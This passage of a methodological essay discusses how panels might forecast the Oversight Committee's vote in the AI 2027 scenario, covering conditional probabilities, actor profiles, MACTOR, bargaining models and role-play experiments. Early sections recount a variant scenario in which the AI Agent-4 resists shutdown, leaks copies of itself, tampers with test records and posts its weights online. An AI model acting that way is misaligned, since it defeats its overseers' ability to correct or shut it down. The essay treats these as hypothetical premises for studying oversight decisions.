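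A panel couldn't learn which ending to expect by interviewing FrontierAI's executives, because the executives don't know whether the training run will work either. The panel would need people who understand training. In the second ending, the leaders of another company, OmniAI, decide to release their model despite worries about misuse. A panel interested in the choices of a few decision-makers could branch on that decision instead.

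Members can also find branch points by comparing their own stories. In Sun's interview, Kokotajlo describes an exercise in which people wrote scenarios for three hours, taped them to a wall in order of how fast things moved, and spent an hour reading them. Two people may find that their stories agree for three years and then diverge because one expects AI to start improving itself rapidly, which makes that point a natural place to branch. Writing alone before comparing also keeps everyone from adopting the first plot someone proposes.

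### Changing a premise

Whether a moment makes a good branch point depends on what the panel assumed earlier. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project made two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, which start 2027 only a month behind. Agent-4, which OpenBrain shuts down in the original slowdown ending, now resists being shut down.

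In September 2027 Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself in case OpenBrain catches it. The copy then starts working with DeepCent's AI. In October the misalignment memo leaks, as before. This time the two American rivals merge, and the president orders Agent-4 and the merged company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

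In this version the president makes the decision, and the Oversight Committee doesn't exist until November. Stopping also means giving up less, because Elaris can keep using Elara-3. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors were three to nine months behind, so the country had no close substitute for Agent-4. AI Futures Project doesn't say how much this influenced the president, but a panel profiling him would want to know.

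The shutdown also achieves less. Agent-4 has already hidden copies of itself in other countries, and in November it posts its weights (the numbers that make up the model) online and offers its services to dozens of governments. OpenBrain's earlier choices about guarding the weights and governments' later choices about whether to run Agent-4 may each now matter more than the shutdown. A panel couldn't profile that many governments the way it might profile ten committee members.

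It's hard to tell which premise caused which difference. AI Futures Project kept the dates the same because changing too many things would make the comparison less clear. But it also made alignment slightly easier, gave AI more persuasive power, and had the American government react somewhat more competently. A more competent government might have shut down Agent-4 even without any close rivals. A panel that wanted to isolate the effect of the rivals would write another version in which they are close, Agent-4 doesn't resist, and the government is as it was in *AI 2027*. A couple of pages ending with the decision would be enough.

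### Attaching probabilities

Once the panel has its branches, it gives each step a conditional probability. As an illustration, suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that a company has a system like Agent-4 by the end of 2027. If it does, there is a 40% chance that staff find warning signs. If they find them, there is a 70% chance that a committee votes on the matter, and if it votes, a 60% chance that it decides to continue. Each step sounds plausible, and a reader who accepts all four may feel that the story is likely. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 8.4%. The rest goes to futures that leave the story along the way:

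| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No such system by the end of 2027 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A system, but nobody finds warning signs | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| Warning signs, but no committee vote | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 6% |
| The committee votes to stop | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 5.6% |
| The committee votes to continue | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 8.4% |

The two branches the panel would write in most detail have a combined probability of 14%. Sun asked Kokotajlo whether scenarios create an illusion of certainty by stacking steps like this. Kokotajlo agreed that the chance of *AI 2027* coming true exactly as written was extremely small, though he expected broad similarities. He hoped other people would write more branches so that readers would see a tree of possible futures. His team held a contest to encourage this, but it drew only about fifteen entries, most of them poor.

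The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this illusion the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People commit it when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one study, some professional forecasters estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and on average gave a higher figure. That figure can't be higher, because every future with both events also includes the break. But the invasion makes the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it, and scenario writers spend months supplying such reasons.

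Adding branches, as Kokotajlo suggests, reminds readers that the first story isn't the only one, but it can also lead the panel to give the possible outcomes probabilities that sum to more than one. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described experts doing this after they thought through detailed scenarios for a country's future. Each scenario became more believable as they worked on it, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the others to compensate. Tetlock found that open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this, so recruiting good forecasters doesn't solve the problem.

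One remedy is to list the branches that nobody has written. *AI 2027* has two endings, but the vote and its result can combine in at least four ways. The members might vote to slow down and lose control anyway, or vote to continue and keep control by luck. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending to show how people might stay in control, not to forecast the most likely result of a vote to slow down.

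Suppose the panel thinks there is a 55% chance that the committee continues, a 70% chance that people lose control if it does, and a 40% chance that they lose control if it votes to slow down. The combinations that match the two published endings are "continue and lose control", at 38.5%, and "slow down and keep control", at 27%. The two unwritten combinations, "slow down and lose control" at 18% and "continue and keep control" at 16.5%, together have a probability of more than a third.

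The panel should then make the probabilities add up to 100%, including one for "something else". For example, a member might give four endings 35, 30, 30 and 25%, which already makes 120%, and then realise that something else has a 20% chance. Dividing every figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% and reduces the first ending from 35% to 25%. This is crude because it assumes that the member exaggerated everything in proportion. It's better to show members the total and ask which figures they would cut. They should also list what "something else" includes, such as a postponed vote, a president who overrules the committee or a court order, because people tend to give a vague category too low a probability.

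The panel can also work backwards, estimating the probability of the last event directly before looking at the product of the steps. Suppose members give a 25% chance that by the end of 2027 some committee has voted to keep using a system it has been warned about, while the chain above gives 8.4%. The direct estimate should be somewhat higher because a committee could reach such a vote by other routes. For example, an outside tester might raise the alarm instead of the company's staff. If the other routes members can think of add only 5 points of the roughly 17-point difference, then either 25% is too high or their estimate for one of the steps is too low. Working backwards from the vote, they may find that they gave the warning signs only 40% because they pictured just one kind of test.

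### Conditional trees

A panel can use the same kind of numbers to decide which branches are worth the work. A simple measure is how far, on average, learning the result of a branch would change the forecast of the final outcome. If p is the probability that an event happens, a is the probability of the outcome if it does, and b is the probability if it doesn't, the average change is 2p(1 − p) times the difference between a and b. With the figures above, the committee's vote scores 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 30, or about 15 percentage points. An event with a 5% chance and a 60-point difference between a and b scores only 5.7. The formula combines two of the tests for a branch point, since p(1 − p) is largest when the choice is evenly balanced and the difference between a and b measures how far apart the futures are.

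The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a more elaborate version. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records across many subjects. The interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree. The 10% floor excludes dramatic events that almost certainly won't occur.

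The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that events could settle. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions that would be settled later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

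Only eight people supplied the scores, and they had to make quick judgements about small probabilities and distant dates. The comparison is also fairly generous, because people often follow a question on a platform out of interest in the answer. Even the most informative question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths that met an ineffectual response, reached only 6.3% of the maximum possible score. McCaslin and colleagues also found the process laborious and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, which would suit a small panel.

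To use the method on the committee, the organiser would replace extinction with the vote and ask each member which earlier event would most change their estimate. Suppose the panel gives a 55% chance of a vote to continue. One member names the leak to the *New York Times*. The panel gives the leak a 50% chance, and puts the chance of a vote to continue at 45% with a leak and 65% without one, so the leak's score is 10 points. Another member asks what would happen if DeepCent were more than six months behind. The panel gives this a 30% chance, and puts the chance of a vote to continue at 20% if so and 70% if not, so the score for DeepCent's lag is 21 points. Although the leak makes the better story, the panel should write separate paths for a distant rival and a close one before it writes a version without the leak.

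## Recording who decides and what each of them wants

Every path the panel writes ends with a vote by the ten members of the Oversight Committee, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say little about them. The members are company leaders and officials, none of them named, and the chief executive is the only one whose plan is described. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the officials are senior people from the Defense Department, and both they and the company's leaders would lose a lot of power by slowing down. To predict the vote, the panel has to work out the rest, and it can start by writing a profile of each member.

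### What goes in a profile

A useful profile has six entries. Formal authority is what the rules let a member do, such as vote, set the agenda or dismiss someone. Informal influence is the ability to change other people's minds or make a decision fail. The other four entries are the member's goals, their beliefs about the facts, what they personally stand to gain or lose, and whom they follow when unsure.

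The table below covers four kinds of committee member. Entries with an asterisk come from the scenario. The others are illustrative guesses that a real panel would have to check, including the guess that a head of research and a White House official sit on the committee.

| | Chief executive | Head of research | White House official | Defence official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | One vote; runs the company | One vote; reports to the chief executive | One vote; reports to the president | One vote; reports to the defence secretary |
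| Informal influence | Employees protested when the White House considered replacing him* | Others rely on his reading of the warning signs | Speaks for the president | Knows whether sabotaging DeepCent would work |
| Goals | Keep the company ahead and independent | Build a system that people can trust | Avoid both a scandal and a defeat by China | Keep America's military lead |
| Beliefs | More training and monitoring will be enough | The warning signs may be real | The experts disagree, so nobody knows | DeepCent is two months behind* |
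| Loss from slowing down | Power*, money | Power*, months of work | Blame if China takes the lead | Power*, access to the best system |
| Follows | Nobody on the committee | The chief executive or the safety team | The president | The defence secretary |

The scenario gives the decision-makers as a group only one personal motive, to avoid losing power, and it favours continuing. In one ending, though, six members vote to slow down, so that motive alone can't determine how they vote. The members may also be wrong about what they would lose. After the vote to slow down, the committee grows to five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and ends up in charge of the most powerful AI in the world. A profile should record what members expect to lose, since they will act on that.

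People rarely admit to such a motive. In a note about committee members who later fantasise about taking over the world, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that they wouldn't describe their thinking that way even to themselves. An executive would think he had to act before the president made the AIs loyal to the president personally. So asking a chief executive whether he is afraid of losing power will reveal little. It's better to list what he controls today, such as staff, money and access to Agent-4, and work out how much of it he would keep under each outcome.

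When people who know the members brief the panel, they can supply many of these facts, such as whom the White House official phones before a difficult decision. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist at New York University, gives another reason not to ask them for a forecast as well. He argues that experts know an unusual amount about a subject but have no reliable way of turning that knowledge into predictions. Two panel members should fill in each profile separately and note the source of every entry. If one thinks the defence official has a lot of influence and the other thinks he has hardly any, the panel knows to research his influence next.

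### Disagreement over goals and over facts

Two members can vote the same way for different reasons, and so respond quite differently to new evidence. Suppose a member assigns probability p to Agent-4 being misaligned. Let H be the harm from keeping a misaligned system and C the harm from stopping a sound one, both as that member sees them. The member should want to stop when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than the member's threshold, C/(C + H).

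For example, three members have these views before and after a new test. The test result is three times as likely if Agent-4 is misaligned as if it is sound.

| Member | Which mistake is worse? | Threshold | Belief before | Belief after | Vote before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Keeping a misaligned system, 9 times | 10% | 30% | 56% | Stop, stop |
| Ben | Stopping a sound one, 3 times | 75% | 30% | 56% | Continue, continue |
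| Carl | Keeping a misaligned system, 9 times | 10% | 5% | 14% | Continue, stop |

Ann and Ben agree about the facts but vote differently because they want different things. Carl has the same goals as Ann but thinks Agent-4 is probably fine. A list of expected votes would group Ben with Carl, even though one more test changes Carl's vote but not Ben's. The panel therefore needs each profile to give both how likely the member thinks misalignment is and how likely it would have to be before they voted to stop.

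Members of this committee may need very strong evidence before they act. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after researchers have isolated several copies and caught them telling contradictory lies about their work. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that this evidence was enough for the company's leaders and would have been far more than enough for most people.

Ben might still respond to other evidence. His estimate of C depends on how quickly DeepCent would catch up, which is also a question of fact. A reliable report that DeepCent was a year behind, or a binding treaty, could lower his threshold more than any test of Agent-4 could raise his belief. But if he would vote to continue even when stopping would not harm the country, because he wants to keep his position, no report about either system will change his vote.

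Goals also affect beliefs. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced that a few fixes have worked. According to the scenario, people have for years been able to find at least one expert willing to call almost anything safe, so a member who wants to continue can choose an adviser who agrees. The panel should therefore ask whose warning each member would accept. A White House official might ignore ten memos from the safety team but change his mind after one call from a scientist he trusts.

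### MACTOR

Profiles describe the members one at a time, but the members also put pressure on each other. Michel Godet, a French futures researcher, developed a method for this called MACTOR (Matrix of Alliances and Conflicts: Tactics, Objectives and Recommendations). *Data Gathering for Actor Analyses* (2017) quotes his reason for it, that forecasters have to understand the intentions of the people involved, how they act on one another, and the constraints on them. *Structural Analysis* dates the method to the late 1980s.

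The analyst begins by listing the people or organisations involved and the objectives they are fighting over. Two matrices then carry most of the work. The matrix of influence records how much each person can affect every other person, from 0 for no influence to 4 for the power to end the other's role altogether. Here is an illustration with three committee members, where each row gives one person's influence on the others:

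| | On the chief executive | On the White House official | On the head of research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | – | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| White House official | 3 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Head of research | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The White House official has the most influence when indirect influence is included, although the chief executive has the most direct influence. The official can put pressure on the chief executive, who can put pressure on the head of research. MACTOR gives such a chain the score of its weaker link. Both links here score 3, so the official gains 3 points of indirect influence over the head of research. The head of research gains 1 point over the official in the same way, because the chief executive's influence on the official is only 1. The totals become 6 for the official, 4 for the chief executive and 3 for the head of research.

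A person who influences others may also be influenced by them, and MACTOR's power score accounts for both. In simplified form, the score is a person's share of all the influence in the group multiplied by I/(I + D), where I is the person's influence over others and D is others' influence over that person. The official has 6 of the group's 13 points of influence and a D of 2, which gives 6/13 × 6/8, or 0.35. The chief executive gets 0.14 and the head of research 0.08. The analyst then rescales the scores so that they average 1, which gives 1.9, 0.7 and 0.4.

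The matrix of positions records what each person thinks of each objective. The sign shows whether they support or oppose it, and the number, up to 4, shows how much they care:

| | Keep using Agent-4 | Stay ahead of DeepCent | More government control of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | +3 | +3 | −4 |
| White House official | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Head of research | −3 | +1 | 0 |

The analyst multiplies each row by that person's power score. On keeping Agent-4, the chief executive's +3 becomes 2.2, the official's +1 becomes 1.9, and the head of research's −3 becomes −1.2. The official cares only a little about the question but counts almost as much as the chief executive, who cares a lot.

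Finally, the analyst compares the rows in pairs to find likely allies and opponents. The chief executive and the official agree on two objectives but strongly disagree on government control. That suggests a bargain where the chief executive accepts more of it and the official supports him on Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the heads of rival companies make a similar deal, supporting a partial nationalisation in return for places in the merged project. A panel that profiled members only on Agent-4 would miss such a deal.

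MACTOR takes a lot of work. Ten members require 90 influence scores, and an article in The Good Men Project on tools for thinking about actors reports Godet's own view that the process takes several months. The scores are judgements, and multiplying them makes them look more exact than they are. The method doesn't forecast the vote, but it helps a panel see indirect pressure and possible trades. A group could do a rough version for the four or five most influential members in an afternoon.

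### Bueno de Mesquita's model

Bueno de Mesquita built a model that does produce a forecast. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, describes both his original version and a more complicated replacement. The original needs three numbers for each person:

- Position is where the person stands on a scale between the two extreme outcomes.
- Influence is how far they could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as possible.
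- Salience is how much priority they give to the issue when it comes up.

Suppose 0 means stopping Agent-4 and 100 means continuing at full speed. The panel sorts the committee into four blocs and multiplies influence by salience to get each bloc's weight. In this illustration every bloc has the same salience, so the weights reflect influence alone:

| Bloc | Position | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
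| Stop | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Limited use | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| Compromise | 70 | 25 | 70 |
| Full speed | 100 | 30 | 100 |

The weighted median is 70, the position at which the running total of the weights first passes half. If people always prefer the option closest to their own position, and their weights count like votes, no other option can beat the weighted median in a one-on-one contest. The weighted mean is (0 × 30 + 40 × 15 + 70 × 25 + 100 × 30)/100, or 53.5.

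If the panel moves 10 points of weight from the compromise bloc to the limited-use bloc, the running total reaches 55 at position 40, so the weighted median drops from 70 to 40. The mean moves only from 53.5 to 50.5. Moving anything more than 5 points would shift the median, and no panel can measure influence that precisely. A panel should report both figures and test small changes in the weights before it trusts either. It should also ask whether anyone would propose the mean, since running Agent-4 at about half speed may not be an option that the decision-makers are considering.

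Misjudging a decision-maker's position can distort the forecast as much as misjudging their weight. Suppose the chief executive holds 20 of the 30 points of weight in the full-speed bloc, but the panel believes his show of neutrality and puts him at 50. The median falls from 70 to 50 and the mean from 53.5 to 43.5. His compromise plan, under which OpenBrain continues at almost full speed, is better evidence of his position than his manner in the meeting.

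The original model then calculates who will put pressure on whom. Each person considers demanding that another adopt their position. The target resists with a probability equal to their salience, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise gives in. If the target resists, the two sides' relative power, including the help each expects from everyone else, determines their chances of winning.

In the 2011 version, a third party's support for one side is its influence times its salience times how much it prefers that side's position. Suppose the full-speed bloc challenges the limited-use bloc, and that preferences depend simply on distance. The stop bloc is 60 points closer to limited use than to full speed, so it contributes 30 × 60 = 1,800 to the limited-use side. The limited-use bloc adds 15 × 60 = 900 of its own. The compromise bloc is halfway between the two and contributes nothing. The full-speed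 bloc's only support is its own 30 × 60 = 1,800, out of a total of 4,500 for both sides, so its chance of winning is 40%.

The full-speed bloc may challenge the limited-use bloc anyway. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. If the limited-use bloc has a salience of 0.5, it has a 0.5 chance of resisting, and the full-speed bloc has a 0.4 chance of winning if it does. The challenge is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.70. Waiting also has a value, because the limited-use bloc may drift towards the median unchallenged. If the status quo is worth 0.5, the drift is worth 0.7 and the two are equally likely, waiting is worth 0.60, so the full-speed bloc challenges. If the limited-use bloc had a 0.9 chance of resisting, the challenge would be worth only 0.46 and the full-speed bloc would wait. A member who cares intensely about Agent-4 can therefore keep their position even with little influence.

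The model repeats these calculations for every pair, from both people's points of view. In the new version, the panel also scores each person on what Bueno de Mesquita calls resolve. A higher score means less resolve, with 0 for someone who will accept no compromise and 100 for someone who will accept any agreement. Nobody knows whether the others prefer coercion to compromise, or whether they would fight back if coerced. Each person starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance, then revises it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

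A committee of ten has 90 ordered pairs of members in every round. A proposal counts as credible if the target would give in to coercion, or if its distance from the target's position is smaller than the target's resolve score. Each person then moves to the weighted mean of the credible proposals they have received, and another round begins. The process stops when the next round would leave people worse off on average. The forecast is the weighted mean of the last round's credible proposals, smoothed over neighbouring rounds. Bueno de Mesquita describes some of these rules, including the stopping rule, as arbitrary.

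### How accurate is the model?

The best-known claim is that the original model was right about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. It comes from evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying that the agency made the forecasts before the events and compared them with its own analysts' forecasts, which rules out fitting the model to known results.

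Bueno de Mesquita himself writes that the figure's meaning isn't as clear as he would like, because most of the reported assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. So outsiders can't rescore the cases or check how often a simple rule such as "nothing will change" would have been right. He also reports an objection from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time.

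Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out precision. Feder found that the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases, and the analysts did so in about half as many. When the two disagreed, the model was right. That is a substantial advantage if it holds, but the finding comes from the same evaluations and has the same problem.

Rebuilding the model independently is also difficult. His 2011 article leaves out most of the rules for estimating costs and changing people's scores between rounds, although he offers versions of the software online. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith of Australia's defence research organisation, is devoted to working out how the original operates.

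Public tests use decisions by the European Union, for which other researchers had collected positions, influence and salience from experts. Only nine issues had resolve scores as well. The errors below are in points on a 100-point scale:

| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New model with resolve scores | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| New model with everyone's resolve set to 50 | 10.1 or 16.0, depending on the influence weights | About 22 |
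| Original model | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Weighted mean of starting positions | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Median of starting positions | 20.0 | 29.4 |

The new model did best, but its inventor ran the test, which covered only nine cases. Its lead also depended on the resolve scores. Without them, its mean error was almost twice that of the weighted mean, which is easy to calculate. The political scientist Christopher Achen had already found, on a larger set of EU decisions, that the weighted mean did at least as well as every complicated model he and his colleagues compared.

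Bueno de Mesquita answers that the EU is a poor test because its members deal with each other constantly and trade votes, while he designed his models for negotiations in which people can threaten one another. The Oversight Committee has features of both. The White House has considered replacing the chief executive and could still threaten to, but the committee's members run a project together and will have many chances to swap favours. A panel should start with the weighted mean and median. If it also runs the full model and gets a very different answer, it should find out which threat or concession caused the difference and ask someone who knows the members whether it is realistic.

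### Does it matter who the members are?

This research is wasted if anyone in the same office would vote the same way. Jones and Olken (2005) review a long tradition of this view in *Do Leaders Matter?*. Tolstoy thought that historical figures were labels people attached to events that no individual controlled. Marx thought leaders had some choice, but only among options that history had set. More recently, political scientists have argued that politicians who compete for the same voters have to move towards the median voter, and that a leader can't change much where many people hold a veto. On this view, a panel needs to know that OpenBrain's chief executive has a rival two months behind him, but it can ignore his character.

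Testing this is difficult because countries often change leaders for reasons that also affect the outcome. Voters remove governments during recessions, for instance, so a recovery under the next leader proves little. Jones and Olken avoided the problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 usable deaths. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then checked whether the changes were unusually large for those countries.

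The variance of the changes in growth after leaders' deaths was 31% higher than normal, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. Growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a death, which is what we would expect if some of the leaders had been good for the economy and others bad.

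The effect came from autocrats. Among them, the estimate rose to 2.1 percentage points, and the effect was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Jones and Olken conclude that the sociologist Max Weber was closest to the truth when he argued that individuals matter where institutions are too weak to constrain them.

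Jones and Olken's study of assassinations, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), uses a different kind of accident, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall minutes before a bomb exploded there. The study compares countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where the attempt failed. According to *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), NBER's summary of the working paper, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt on one. Assassinations of democratic leaders didn't substantially change institutions.

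The results for democracies don't prove that democratic leaders are interchangeable. As Jones and Olken point out, their test can't detect a leader's effect when the successor closely resembles the person replaced. A vice-president from the same party may carry on with the same policies. They also cite evidence that legislators follow their own beliefs as well as their voters' wishes, and that monetary policy has differed between Federal Reserve chairs. The Federal Reserve example is especially relevant because a chair has to work through a committee inside a strong institution.

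Showing that leaders matter is also much easier than showing which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth since 1950. Of the 650 leaders with complete data and at least three years in office, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero. That group included forgotten figures and left out some famous ones. Autocrats weren't over-represented, because growth in their countries is so erratic that even a large effect is hard to detect.

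Average growth while a leader was in office, the most obvious evidence of that leader's effect, gave worse estimates than assuming that no leader had any effect. A panel could easily make the same mistake by judging OpenBrain's chief executive on the company's success. That success is weak evidence of his judgement, since the company's lead may owe more to money, timing or its researchers. His response the last time somebody asked him to delay a product is better evidence, though a single decision can also mislead.

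National growth over five years is very different from one vote in a company, so these studies can only suggest where to look. Individuals matter most when few people can block them, when the situation has no precedent, and when their incentives conflict. Offices matter most when superiors give clear instructions or when every option but one would end a career. The Oversight Committee partly fits both descriptions. Nine colleagues can outvote any member, which limits what one person can do. But the committee has never faced such a choice, little outside it can quickly overrule it, and changing two votes would lead to a different ending. Replacing an official who simply does what the president wants would not change the outcome, though replacing the president might.

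A panel can test which committee members need individual research before spending weeks on ten biographies. For each member, it imagines a typical holder of the same office in their place and estimates the result again. Suppose the panel gives a 55% chance that the committee continues using Agent-4. With a typical defence official, the figure is 54%, so a description of the job is enough for that member. With a typical chief executive, who proposes no compromise and has no loyal staff, it falls to 40%, so the panel should focus its interviews on the real chief executive.

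## Testing the decision by role-play

Even with a profile of every member of the Oversight Committee, the panel has to guess how the members would respond to each other, such as whether the head of research would back down if the chief executive offered a compromise. In a role-play exercise, people act as the decision-makers and the panel records what they choose. Ten people in a room can make the offers and replies that a forecaster working alone would have to imagine.

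The organiser has to include roles for the people whose decision is being forecast. According to Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001), senior American officers once used role-play to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam, and found that limited bombing would fail. The president chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. The officers had correctly predicted the effects of the bombing, but a forecaster who wanted to predict the president's choice would have needed a role-play of the president and his advisers.

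### Running an exercise

Kesten Green's procedure is detailed enough to copy. One case in Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, is a real pay dispute between nurses and their managers. Each group had five players: two for management, two for the union and a mediator. Players read a description of their own role, adopted it, and only then read about the dispute. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged a meeting. If the two sides hadn't agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator. Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour. Each player then matched the group's decision to one on a printed list or, if time had run out, marked the decision the group would probably have reached.

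Players should read their role before the description of the situation because people interpret facts to suit their side. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which everyone read the same material about a legal dispute, but half had already been told to act for the complainant and half for the defendant. The two groups' estimates of a fair judgement diverged.

For the vote on Agent-4, the organiser would recruit ten players and turn each member's profile into a one-page brief. Everyone would also receive the safety team's memo, the reply to it and the decision rule. Some briefs would contain private information. The defence official might learn how likely sabotage of DeepCent is to work, and the chief executive would be told that he wants to keep using Agent-4 but prefers to look neutral. He shouldn't be told to propose extra training and monitoring, because the panel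 would then learn only how the others react to that compromise. If six of eight people playing the chief executive think of it themselves, the panel learns that it is an obvious move.

The game could have two rounds. In the first, members hear both sides and vote privately. In the second, they talk in twos and threes, propose motions and take a final vote. The organiser can then compare the votes and ask anyone who changed their mind why. A note-taker records the tally and the exact wording of the motion, since a vote for "enhanced monitoring" may leave Agent-4 running. The organiser then repeats the game with ten new people, because the first ten know how their game ended.

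### How accurate is role-play?

Green compared role-play with game theorists' forecasts and unaided judgement on six real conflicts whose outcomes he knew. The 933 role-players, mostly students, produced 158 forecasts. The game theorists were specialists in mathematical models of strategic choice. The people using unaided judgement, also mostly students, only read about a conflict before forecasting. Forecasts from role-play matched the actual decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Choosing at random from the lists of possible decisions would have been right 27% of the time.

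Some commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast in published work. He combined them with five of the original six:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
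|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and owners dispute pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steel company decides whether to buy new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
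| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. The most common role-play answer was right in seven, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. These results would have surprised most people. Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and others with an interest in conflict how accurate they expected each method to be, and the median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play by novices.

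The steel company is the case closest to the Oversight Committee. Green took it from a television documentary about British Steel, where senior managers with conflicting interests had to choose whether to buy no new plants, one or two. Seventeen groups of ten players role-played the decision, and ten groups chose two plants, as the company had. Random guessing would get ten or more of the 17 right only about 3% of the time. Most of the game theorists thought the company would buy no new plants.

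### Objections to the experiments

Green used only eight conflicts and doesn't claim that they represent conflicts in general. He may have picked ones that are unusually hard to judge from the outside, which would exaggerate role-play's advantage. But that advantage was about the same in easy and hard conflicts. Role-play reduced errors by 49% compared with game theorists in the four conflicts they found easiest, and by 45% in the four they found hardest.

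The game theorists may not have tried very hard. Green wrote to 558 and got usable answers from 21, who were unpaid and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Six others refused because they thought game theory was the wrong tool. Five economics students rated the game theorists' explanations for signs that they had applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. The study therefore tested the answers game theorists give to an emailed problem, and a formal model might do better. However, game theorists with more experience and those who took longer were no more accurate.

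A more serious difficulty for a panel is that the unaided judges were mostly students who knew nothing about the people involved, while a panel that has spent weeks on profiles should know more. But expertise may not help much. Conflict experts who use no formal method also get only about one forecast in three right, and those who first list similar past conflicts and their outcomes get 45%.

The lists of possible decisions also made the task easier. Green compiled most of them after the conflicts were over, so the real outcome was always among the options. This helped all three methods, but a panel forecasting a future vote could leave the real outcome off its list. The accuracy figure also doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote, because the lists had three to six options and a random guess between two is right half the time.

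In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) defended the design by arguing that most of its biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and could take as long as they liked. He was not a neutral judge, because he had supplied four of the six conflicts and much of the data, and had promised Green that the journal would publish the paper if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. Armstrong proposed leaving out the one conflict where game theorists were more accurate than role-play (84% against 76%). Without it, game theorists did no better than chance (28%) and role-play was right 61% of the time.

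Armstrong left out the case in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products, because nobody played the consumers or the regulator. He thinks role-play helps most when the parties respond to each other. But he made the exclusion after seeing the results, and it suggests a limit on the method. If the members of the Oversight Committee all want roughly the same thing, a panel may learn as much by working out what would serve them as by role-play. Role-play has more to offer if the officials and the company's leaders want different things and have to bargain. Armstrong himself suggested that somebody who believes in game theory should repeat the experiments.

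### What a frequency means

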